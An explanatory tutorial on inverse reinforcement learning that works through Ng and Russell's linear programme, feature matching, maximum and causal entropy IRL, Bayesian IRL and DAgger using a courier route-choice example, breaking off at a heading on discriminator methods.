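# Inferring Rewards and Intentions from Imperfect Demonstrations

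## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is aiming at from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which gives a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on human feedback, treats such an algorithm as a mapping from rewards to behaviour. IRL gets its name from the inverse mapping, from behaviour to rewards.

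Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and gave three algorithms for solving it. Economists independently arrived at much the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

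One of Ng and Russell's two reasons for inferring rewards was scientific. Reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and such a model needs a reward. We cannot directly observe how a bee weighs nectar against distance. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds, from Russell's abstract, that models of human and animal behaviour are difficult to specify by hand. Economists also want to infer people's preferences. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the tax, so past sales alone cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes.

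The other reason is practical. A machine that learns by reinforcement needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A chess reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but a reward for scrambling an egg or driving is harder to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a programmer would have to state exactly how to trade the different goals of driving off against each other. Guessing is risky because an optimiser can exploit a reward function in ways its designer never wanted, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. But people who cannot write the reward for driving can usually still drive, and a machine can learn from recordings of them doing it.

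These purposes have different standards of success. An engineer can accept a wrong reward if a machine that maximises it behaves well wherever it has to work. But the biologist has failed if the inferred reward is wrong, however well it reproduces the bee's flight.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work describes behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the world is in some state. The decision maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action and not on how things got there. In symbols an MDP is a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ), where

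- S is the set of states and A the set of actions;
- p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- r(s,a) is the reward function, which gives each state and action a number;
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The *return* of a sequence of steps is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

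With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. Any γ below 1 also keeps the return finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return that the MDP allows, and the *suboptimality* of any other policy is how far its expected return falls short of that. To compare single actions one needs their long-run value, because an action can cost something now and pay later (a sacrifice in chess, say). Write Q(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

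Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the largest Q.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the *demonstrator* is the person or system that produced it, whether skilled or not. The recording doesn't include rewards, so they have to be inferred.

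One more quantity turns up constantly. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ],

where the indicator 1(…) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Its use is that the expected return of a policy is just the sum of d(s,a) · r(s,a) over all pairs. Everything about the behaviour that bears on the return sits in d, and everything about the aim sits in r. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every possible reward, so no reward whatever can rank one above the other.

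### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy in an MDP whose reward the programmer has fixed. IRL looks for the reward r, given the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and the demonstrator's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the most basic version, which starts from a known environment and an *optimal* policy and looks for the reward that makes the policy optimal. Ng and Russell also considered the more realistic case, in which the observer has a finite set of recorded trajectories instead of the whole policy.

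IRL and imitation learning can start from the same demonstrations, but imitation learning produces a policy, while IRL produces a reward. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function from recorded states to recorded actions, and a machine can run the result at once. With IRL, a planning or reinforcement learning algorithm must still optimise the reward before a machine can act. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular junction, whereas IRL might teach it to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference it can also apply at junctions the expert never visited.

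### A courier with three routes

A small example makes the inference concrete enough to do by hand. A courier drives from a depot to a customer and can take one of three routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and costs 4 euros in tolls. Route B takes 15 minutes and costs 1 euro. Route C takes 25 minutes and also costs 1 euro. Suppose the courier's reward is

r = −[w × minutes + (1 − w) × toll],

with w somewhere between 0 and 1. The observer knows the routes and the form of the reward but not w, so the whole of the courier's aim comes down to this one number. It amounts to a price for time: a courier with weight w will pay up to w/(1 − w) euros to save a minute.

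This is an MDP with a single decision. The state is the depot, the actions are the three routes, and delivery ends the episode. Discounting therefore has no effect, the Q-value of each route is its reward, and the occupancy measure is the share of trips that take each route.

Putting the figures in gives −(4 + 6w) for A, −(1 + 14w) for B and −(1 + 24w) for C. Route A beats B when 4 + 6w is less than 1 + 14w, so w must exceed 3/8. This is because A costs three euros more than B and saves eight minutes, which makes it the better choice when a minute is worth more than 37.5 cents. Route C never beats B, because it has the same toll and takes ten minutes longer. The two tie only at w = 0, when time doesn't affect the reward.

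Two hypotheses about the courier are enough for most purposes. Either she saves money (w = 0.2, or 25 cents a minute) or she saves time (w = 0.6, or 1.50 euros a minute).

| Route | Minutes | Toll (euros) | Reward if w = 0.2 | Reward if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −5.2 | −7.6 |
| B | 15 | 1 | −3.8 | −9.4 |
| C | 25 | 1 | −5.8 | −15.4 |

The money-saver's best route is B and the time-saver's is A. Real applications have the same structure but involve far more numbers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It used a reward with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

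### From reward to behaviour

Suppose the courier takes route A. To infer that she is in a hurry, and so that w is large, we need a premise about how her reward shapes her choices. If she picked routes by rolling a die, we would learn nothing about w from the trip. If she were trying to lose her job, the trip might suggest that w is small. Every inference of this kind depends on a *behavioural model*, an assumed link from a reward to the behaviour it produces, and different models lead to different conclusions from the same trip.

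The simplest behavioural model is *optimality*, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes an action with the largest Q. Under this model, a trip on A implies that w is at least 3/8, and a trip on B implies that w is at most 3/8. These inferences are clear but very brittle. If the courier takes A on nine days and B on the tenth, the only value that fits is w = 3/8, where she is indifferent between A and B. A single trip on C implies that w = 0, so if her log contains both A and C, no value of w fits. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem. An optimal policy normally prescribes one action per state, but real people in the same observed state do different things, which the model cannot explain.

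*Boltzmann rationality* loosens the link. The demonstrator takes better actions more often, but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in state s. More briefly, π(a|s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s,a)). The number β (beta), which is zero or more, is the *rationality coefficient*. At beta = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as beta grows the choice closes in on the optimal one. What counts is the gap between options, since the log of the odds of one action against another equals beta times the difference in their Q values. So the model makes small mistakes common and expensive ones rare.

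With beta = 1, the money-saving courier takes B on 72 per cent of her trips, A on 18 per cent and C on 10 per cent. The time-saving courier takes A on 86 per cent and B on 14 per cent, and takes C about once in 2,800 trips. With beta = 5, the money-saver takes B 99.9 per cent of the time. No log of trips is now impossible under the model, because every route has some probability under every w, but trips can still favour one w over another to varying degrees. One trip on A is 4.8 times as likely from the time-saver as from the money-saver, which is a reason to lean towards w = 0.6 but far from proof.

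Route C shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed model of the driver. Under Boltzmann rationality with beta = 1, one trip on C is about 280 times as likely from the money-saver as from the time-saver, because C is only 2 units worse than her best route for the money-saver but 7.8 units worse for the time-saver. That single trip would nearly settle which hypothesis is right. If the courier instead picks her best route except on one day in twenty, when she is distracted and chooses among the three at random, C is equally likely under both hypotheses and the same trip is no evidence for either. The assumption of optimality, applied above to the same log, gives w = 0, which is neither hypothesis.

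The Boltzmann formula, which many people describe as a model of mistakes, can equally describe someone who makes none. Economists derive it by assuming that each option carries an extra payoff that the chooser sees and the observer does not (the courier knows that there is a street market on route A this morning), and that she always takes the option that is best for her overall. If those hidden payoffs are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer will find that her choices follow the Boltzmann probabilities exactly, with beta equal to one over the scale of the hidden payoffs. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who recast IRL as finding a probability distribution over rewards, used the same formula, but Rawat and Rust read the randomness in their version as error in optimisation. For a single choice like the courier's, the two readings give identical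 probabilities. Over several steps the probabilities differ slightly, because a chooser who expects more hidden payoffs later will value future states differently.

Neither model specifies what the demonstrator believes. IRL generally takes the environment as given, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes in its account of the wider problem of attributing both beliefs and goals. Suppose the courier wrongly believes that roadworks still hold up route A, so that it takes 20 minutes. She will take B whatever the value of her w, and an observer who assumes she knows the true time will conclude that she is careful with money. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) models agents that can hold such mistaken beliefs. They know the basic structure of their task but not its parameters, and the method infers their beliefs about those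 parameters from their actions. The paper tests the method on a simulated version of a neuroscience task in which the player catches fireflies in virtual reality.

An observer who knows the reward can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred the server's beliefs about which serves work. They could do this because few people doubt what a tennis professional is trying to achieve. With couriers, and with people generally, the observer usually knows neither the aim nor the beliefs for certain, and three difficulties follow.

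Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even when the form of the reward is fixed, an optimal courier who always takes B could have any w from 0 to 3/8. If the form is not fixed, a reward that gives every action the same number fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. They misjudge travel times, look only a few steps ahead, and vary in skill between tasks and from day to day. An observer who assumes optimality must interpret each resulting mistake as a preference, as happened with the single trip on C.

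The errors are also unlabelled. A log of seven trips on B, two on A and one on C doesn't record which trips the courier regretted. The trip on C may have been a wrong turn, or she may like the view along the river, which the assumed reward leaves out. To tell these apart, the observer needs something besides the log, such as an assumption about how the courier errs or someone's advice on which trips to trust.

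## How does an algorithm recover a reward from demonstrations?

The first algorithm in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* handles the basic case, in which the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's whole policy, and assumes that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell describe every reward that would make the policy optimal, then select one by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities.

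### The linear programme

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Relabel the actions so that a₁ is whatever the demonstrator does in each state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The value V of a state, if the demonstrator carries on as observed, is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. So V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to

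V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator's action is at least as good as a if it leads, on average, to states that are at least as valuable, so P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Everything to the left of R comes from the environment and the observed policy, so these are ordinary linear inequalities in the unknown reward.

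The trouble is that R = 0 satisfies all of them. One might demand that the observed policy be the *only* optimal one, but the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why this barely helps: it excludes zero itself and still admits rewards arbitrarily close to zero. (Take any reward that passes and divide it by a million.) Ng and Russell therefore add a criterion. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they choose the one that maximises

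Σₛ [value of the demonstrator's action in s − value of the next-best action in s] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|.

The algorithm also caps the size of each R(s), since scaling the reward up would otherwise widen the gaps without limit. The λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states.

This criterion largely determines the answer in the courier example. If she always takes A, the inequalities give w ≥ 3/8, as before. Her margin over the next-best route is 8w − 3, which is largest at w = 1, so the criterion selects a courier who would pay any toll to save a second. If she always takes B, her margin is the smaller of 3 − 8w (over A) and 10w (over C). This is largest where the two are equal, so the criterion selects w = 1/6, or 20 cents a minute. The trips on A fit w = 0.6 as well as they fit w = 1. The criterion selects w = 1 because the margin is wider there, and there is no obvious reason why real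 people should have wide margins.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from a version that also covers rewards on state-action pairs. A reward r makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when there is a list of state values v such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a,

and the average of v over starting states equals the demonstrator's return. Any v that meets the inequality is an upper bound on what a policy can earn, so nobody can beat a demonstrator who reaches the bound. The rewards that pass this test form the feasible reward set, which still includes the constant rewards. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a reward that actually generates the specified policy. They do so with a form of support vector machine, a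 classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin.

However one chooses among the candidate rewards, the demonstrator has to be optimal, so a single mistake can rule out every informative reward. The observer also has to know the demonstrator's whole policy, including what she would do in states she never visited. Ng and Russell's third algorithm removes this second requirement by working from recorded trajectories. It searches for weights on known features under which the demonstrator earns more reward than the other policies in a growing list.

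### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng took up that version four years later with a more modest goal. They wanted a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under her true reward, whatever that reward is.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w is now a list of k unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit something, and another whether it is in the middle lane. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

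μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

Since the reward is linear in the features, the expected return is w·μ(π). So if a policy π has feature expectations within distance ε of the demonstrator's, written μ_E, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted w, so the learner can match the demonstrator's return without knowing her weights.

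To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng use a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that trains a support vector machine. A simpler version, the projection method, sets the weights to μ_E − μ̄, where μ̄ is the value of μ for a mix of the policies found so far. Following a mix means choosing one policy at random, with set probabilities, at the start of each trip and keeping to it until the end. In Abbeel and Ng's tests on a 128-by-128 grid where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, the projection method converged slightly faster than the original.

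The ten trips in the courier's log, seven on B, two on A and one on C, average 15 minutes and 1.60 euros. Those two averages are her feature expectations, left in raw units to keep the arithmetic simple. The projection method starts from a policy that always takes C and stops when the distance falls below 0.1.

| Round | Weight on minutes | Weight on tolls | Best route for these weights | Mix after the round |
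|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +0.6 | A | 64.9% A, 35.1% C |
| 2 | −0.27 | −1.35 | B | 19.6% A, 69.7% B, 10.6% C |
| 3 | −0.08 | +0.01 | stop (distance 0.08) | |

In round 1 the weights are the difference between the log and route C, which takes ten minutes longer than her average and costs 60 cents less. After two rounds the mix is very close to the log, and for a courier with w = 0.6 its return differs from hers by less than 0.05. But the weights on tolls in rounds 1 and 3 are positive, which would mean she prefers paying them. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on matching the features, and they note that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the weights as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far, while the policy search looks for behaviour that the classifier labels as the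 demonstrator's. Adversarial methods later built on the same idea with neural networks.

Matching also reproduces the courier's mistakes. A policy that always takes B has the same average time as her log but costs 1 euro a trip instead of 1.60, so it is better for every w below 1. Abbeel and Ng's first suggestion avoids this problem but takes some human work, because the designer has to test the policies on the list and pick an acceptable one. With k features, the designer needs to examine at most k + 1 policies, and here anyone who looked at the three routes would choose B.

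Abbeel and Ng also prove how much data is enough. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. With ten features, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 on returns that can never exceed 10, and 95 per cent confidence, that comes to about 12,000. This is a worst-case figure, so a learner may need far fewer. If the true reward includes something the features leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest omission.

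### Maximum entropy

In most problems, many policies match the same feature averages. If the courier's map had a fourth route that took 15 minutes and cost 1.60 euros, a courier who always took it would have the same averages as the log. Rawat and Rust, citing a 2010 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, describe a further problem with margin methods. These methods require the demonstration to outscore every alternative by a margin, but real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the demonstrator cared about.

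Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already proposed a probabilistic approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Among all the probability distributions over behaviour that match the observed features, they choose the one with the most entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The idea comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued that a distribution should contain no assumptions beyond what the data require.

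The derivation is short when the environment has no randomness. Write τ for a whole trajectory, f(τ) for its discounted feature totals, and f̂ for the average of those totals over the demonstrations. We want to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and λ for the total, and set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero:

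−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

The multipliers θ can be read as reward weights, because θ·f(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under a reward with those weights. Each trajectory's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its return. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole trajectories, with the rationality coefficient absorbed into the size of θ.

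To find θ, maximise the probability of the demonstrations. Their average log-likelihood is L(θ) = θ·f̂ − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z gives the average features that the model predicts, so

∇L(θ) = f̂ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the current weights predict, its weight goes up. The function L is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower peak. At the top the gradient is zero, and the features match.

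For the courier's log, both weights start at zero, so all three routes are equally likely and the model predicts averages of 16.67 minutes and 2 euros, against the observed 15 and 1.60. The gradient is (−1.67, −0.40), so both weights turn negative. They settle at −0.195 per minute and −0.742 per euro, where the model reproduces the log's route shares of 20, 70 and 10 per cent exactly. These weights correspond to w = 0.21 and beta = 0.94, which is very close to the money-saver. No w fit the same log under the assumption of optimality.

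Ziebart and his colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust report that its accuracy on held-out routes was nearly 80 per cent.

#### When the environment is random

When chance affects the outcome, the 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions, which introduces a bias. Suppose the courier chooses between a road with a certain return of −3 and a road over a drawbridge, with a return of 0 if the bridge is down and −6 if it is up. The bridge is equally likely to be up or down, so both roads average −3. The safe road gets weight e⁻³, about 0.05, and the bridge road gets ½(e⁰ + e⁻⁶), about 0.50. The model therefore predicts that she takes the bridge on 91 per cent of trips, as though she could choose whether it is down. An observer who fitted this model to a courier who in fact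 splits her trips evenly would wrongly conclude that she dislikes something about the bridge. Rawat and Rust call this bias risk-seeking and trace it to an entropy that counts the environment's randomness together with the courier's.

Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 paper replaced that entropy with *causal entropy*,

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

which counts only the randomness in her choices, given what she knows when she makes them. Maximising it under the same feature constraint gives

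Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),
V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

where f(s,a) is the list of features for one step and the sum in the second line runs over actions. The first line averages over outcomes before anything is exponentiated, so the two roads come out equal. The gradient is still observed minus expected feature counts, and in an environment without randomness the two versions agree. The formulas are also those of the economists' hidden-payoff model. By 2022 this was the most popular formulation of IRL, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

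The method tolerates occasional errors but not habitual ones. Kim and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, even where it isn't optimal. If an outdated satnav sends the courier down C nine times for every trip on B, the fitted weight on minutes is +0.22 (the log of 9, divided by the ten extra minutes C takes), which wrongly implies that she prefers longer drives.

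### Bayesian IRL and the four trips

Maximum entropy IRL ends with one set of weights and no indication of how nearly another set would have done. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) gives every candidate reward a probability instead. It starts from a *prior* P(r), the observer's probability for each reward before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(r|D) ∝ P(D|r) P(r).

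Here D is the set of demonstrated state-action pairs and P(r|D) is the *posterior*, the probability of each reward after seeing them. The *likelihood* P(D|r) comes from Boltzmann rationality, with one factor for each recorded choice:

P(D|r) = Π exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)).

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) describe beta as the observer's confidence that the demonstrator is optimal. They note that the product form allows demonstrations to be fragments, or even unconnected state-action pairs.

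Now let the courier take route A four times. Set beta to 1, and give the time-saver (w = 0.6) and the money-saver (w = 0.2) equal prior probability. The rewards of A, B and C are −7.6, −9.4 and −15.4 for the time-saver, so dividing top and bottom by exp(−7.6) gives

P(A | w = 0.6) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.8 + e^−7.8) = 1 / 1.1657 = 0.8578.

The money-saver's rewards are −5.2, −3.8 and −5.8, so

P(A | w = 0.2) = 1 / (1 + e^1.4 + e^−0.6) = 1 / 5.6040 = 0.1784.

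One trip favours the time-saver by 5.6040/1.1657 = 4.807 to 1. Given w, the trips are independent, so their ratios multiply, and four trips favour her by 4.807⁴, or about 534 to 1. The separate likelihoods, 0.8578⁴ = 0.5415 and 0.1784⁴ = 0.001014, give the same ratio. With equal priors, the posterior probability of w = 0.6 is 534/535, or 99.8 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the prior and on beta. If the observer had initially thought money-savers were a hundred times as common, the odds would be only about 5 to 1. If the courier then makes one trip on C, which is 279 times as likely from a money-saver, the equal-prior odds fall from 534 to about 1.9, so one unusual trip nearly cancels the evidence from four ordinary ones. A lower beta would reduce that trip's effect.

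The odds also compare only two values of w. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the posterior after the four trips on A has a mean of about 0.77. Only about 1 per cent of the probability lies below 3/8, where B would be her best route. So the observer can be fairly sure that time matters to her, but much less sure how much it matters.

When a reward has many weights, it is infeasible to add up the posterior over every possible reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. In a simple version, the algorithm starts at some reward, proposes a nearby one, and computes the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the current one's. If the new reward is more probable, the algorithm moves there. If it is less probable, the algorithm moves with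 probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays. In the two-hypothesis case, a walk at w = 0.2 always accepts a move to 0.6, while a walk at 0.6 accepts a move back with probability 1/534. In the long run the walk spends 534/535 of its time at 0.6, which matches the posterior probability of that weight. The observer can then average the sampled weights or take the single most probable reward.

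Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's finding that Ng and Russell's margin-based linear programme corresponds to taking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates on rewards that are mostly zero. In effect, Ng and Russell had added a general assumption about rewards to the evidence.

Rawat and Rust also criticise the Q-values in Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. These assume that the demonstrator will act optimally from the next step on, although the same formula has her choosing imperfectly at every step. Suppose a driver can reach the customer by a direct road or by a second road that later forks in two, and all three routes are equally good. At the depot both roads have the same Q-value, so the formula puts half the traffic on each, which leaves a quarter for each fork. Causal entropy gives each complete route a third. Rawat and Rust treat the uneven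 split as a bias, but it is less clear which split describes people better. If the forks were just two lanes of the same street, it would be odd for them to draw two thirds of the traffic.

### The cost of planning

For a courier with one decision, Q is the reward. In a longer task, Q depends on everything that could happen later, so to compute how likely the demonstrations are under a candidate reward, an algorithm must first solve a full planning problem to work out how someone with that reward would behave. Abbeel and Ng solve one on every pass through their loop, and Ramachandran and Amir solve one for every sample. Maximum entropy IRL solves one for every gradient step, with a backward pass through the equations for Q and V and then a forward pass to count the features that the resulting policy collects. Ng and Russell's first programme does not require planning because it already has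 the demonstrator's whole policy, which makes V a fixed linear function of R.

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of states. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the simplest planning method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds, but each takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, so one round of policy iteration could take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

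Bayesian IRL can avoid some of this work because successive samples are close together. Ramachandran and Amir start from the previous sample's policy and usually need only a few steps to correct it. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turns Abbeel and Ng's entire problem into one linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster than existing methods in the paper's experiments.

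In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced another shortcut, which estimates the demonstrator's choice probabilities directly from the data. If the reward is linear in k features, one can then compute the discounted features that follow each action under those estimated choices. These don't depend on the weights, so solving k + 1 systems of linear equations once is enough, and the search for the weights needs no further planning. This makes the reward estimate less precise, because errors in the estimated choices carry over into it. A later method by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira re-estimates the choices from the fitted reward. Rawat and Rust judge it slower than Hotz and Miller's shortcut but as precise as the full calculation, provided it converges.

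Exact solutions are infeasible for robots with continuous movements. Guided Cost Learning (2016) represents the reward with a neural network and improves the policy for only a few iterations after each change to the reward. The partly trained policy produces trajectories in the wrong proportions, so the method reweights them to approximate an optimal policy's behavior.

All of these methods need either a model of the environment or a way to try actions in it. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) estimate Hotz and Miller's table from the recorded transitions alone, using temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that updates each state's value using the states that followed it. Rawat and Rust report Adusumilli and Eckardt's view that the full calculation makes better use of the data when an observer knows the general form of the transition probabilities, but loses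 that advantage as the transition model becomes richer.

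## When is recovering a reward better than copying the behaviour?

Suppose roadworks add 25 minutes to route B, so it now takes 40 minutes. A program that has copied the courier's ten trips will still send 70 per cent of deliveries down B, because it has learned only the route shares. Given the new times, the maximum entropy weights fitted to the same trips predict 65 per cent of trips on A, 33 per cent on C and 2 per cent on B, which is a sensible response to the roadworks if the weights are roughly right.

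If nothing on the map changes, an accurate copy of the courier's behaviour does as well as the courier and takes very little effort to make. So the case for recovering a reward depends partly on whether the setting will change. It also depends on how accurate the copy is, since a copy can go wrong even if the setting stays the same.

### How small mistakes compound

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, which normally assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A cloned policy breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions determine which states it reaches next.

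Split route B into T = 100 junctions, and let the cloned driver take a wrong turn at one in a thousand of the junctions that the courier drove through (ε = 0.001). A wrong turn puts it on streets that are missing from the recordings. Assume the worst, which is that it never finds its way back. Then a mistake at the first junction spoils all 100 and a mistake at the last spoils one, so the expected number of junctions spent off the route is

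Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≈ εT²/2,

where t runs from 1 to T. That comes to 4.9 junctions. For a route of 200 junctions it comes to 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. If the driver always got back on course by the next junction, the two figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result. Let J(π) be the total cost of policy π over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let π* be the demonstrator's policy. If the clone errs at a rate ε *on the states the demonstrator visits*, then

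J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight, meaning that some problems do produce quadratic growth. It is still a worst case, and mistakes do less damage on most street maps than on the one I assumed.

More recordings lower ε, but they may not help in the states the clone reaches after a mistake. Ross and colleagues trained a program to copy a person's steering in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. The clone kept falling off, and more recorded laps did not improve it, because the laps were nearly identical and contained little about how to recover. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against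 an obstacle, a position the demonstrator had never been in.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

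The courier now has to advise on streets she would never have driven down, which is exactly the information the recordings lacked. Suppose the resulting policy errs at rate ε *on the states it visits itself*. Its cost then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. On a grid of city streets u is small, and the cost grows only linearly with the length of the trip. But if a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. Advice on how to recover is useless where recovery is impossible.

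In the kart game, DAgger's policy never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Mario, its best policy covered about 3,030 units of a stage that averaged between 4,200 and 4,300, much farther than the clone. But DAgger needs the demonstrator in every round to label the states that a partly trained policy reaches. For many tasks that is impractical or impossible, so people still learn from fixed recordings.

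### Matching behaviour with a discriminator

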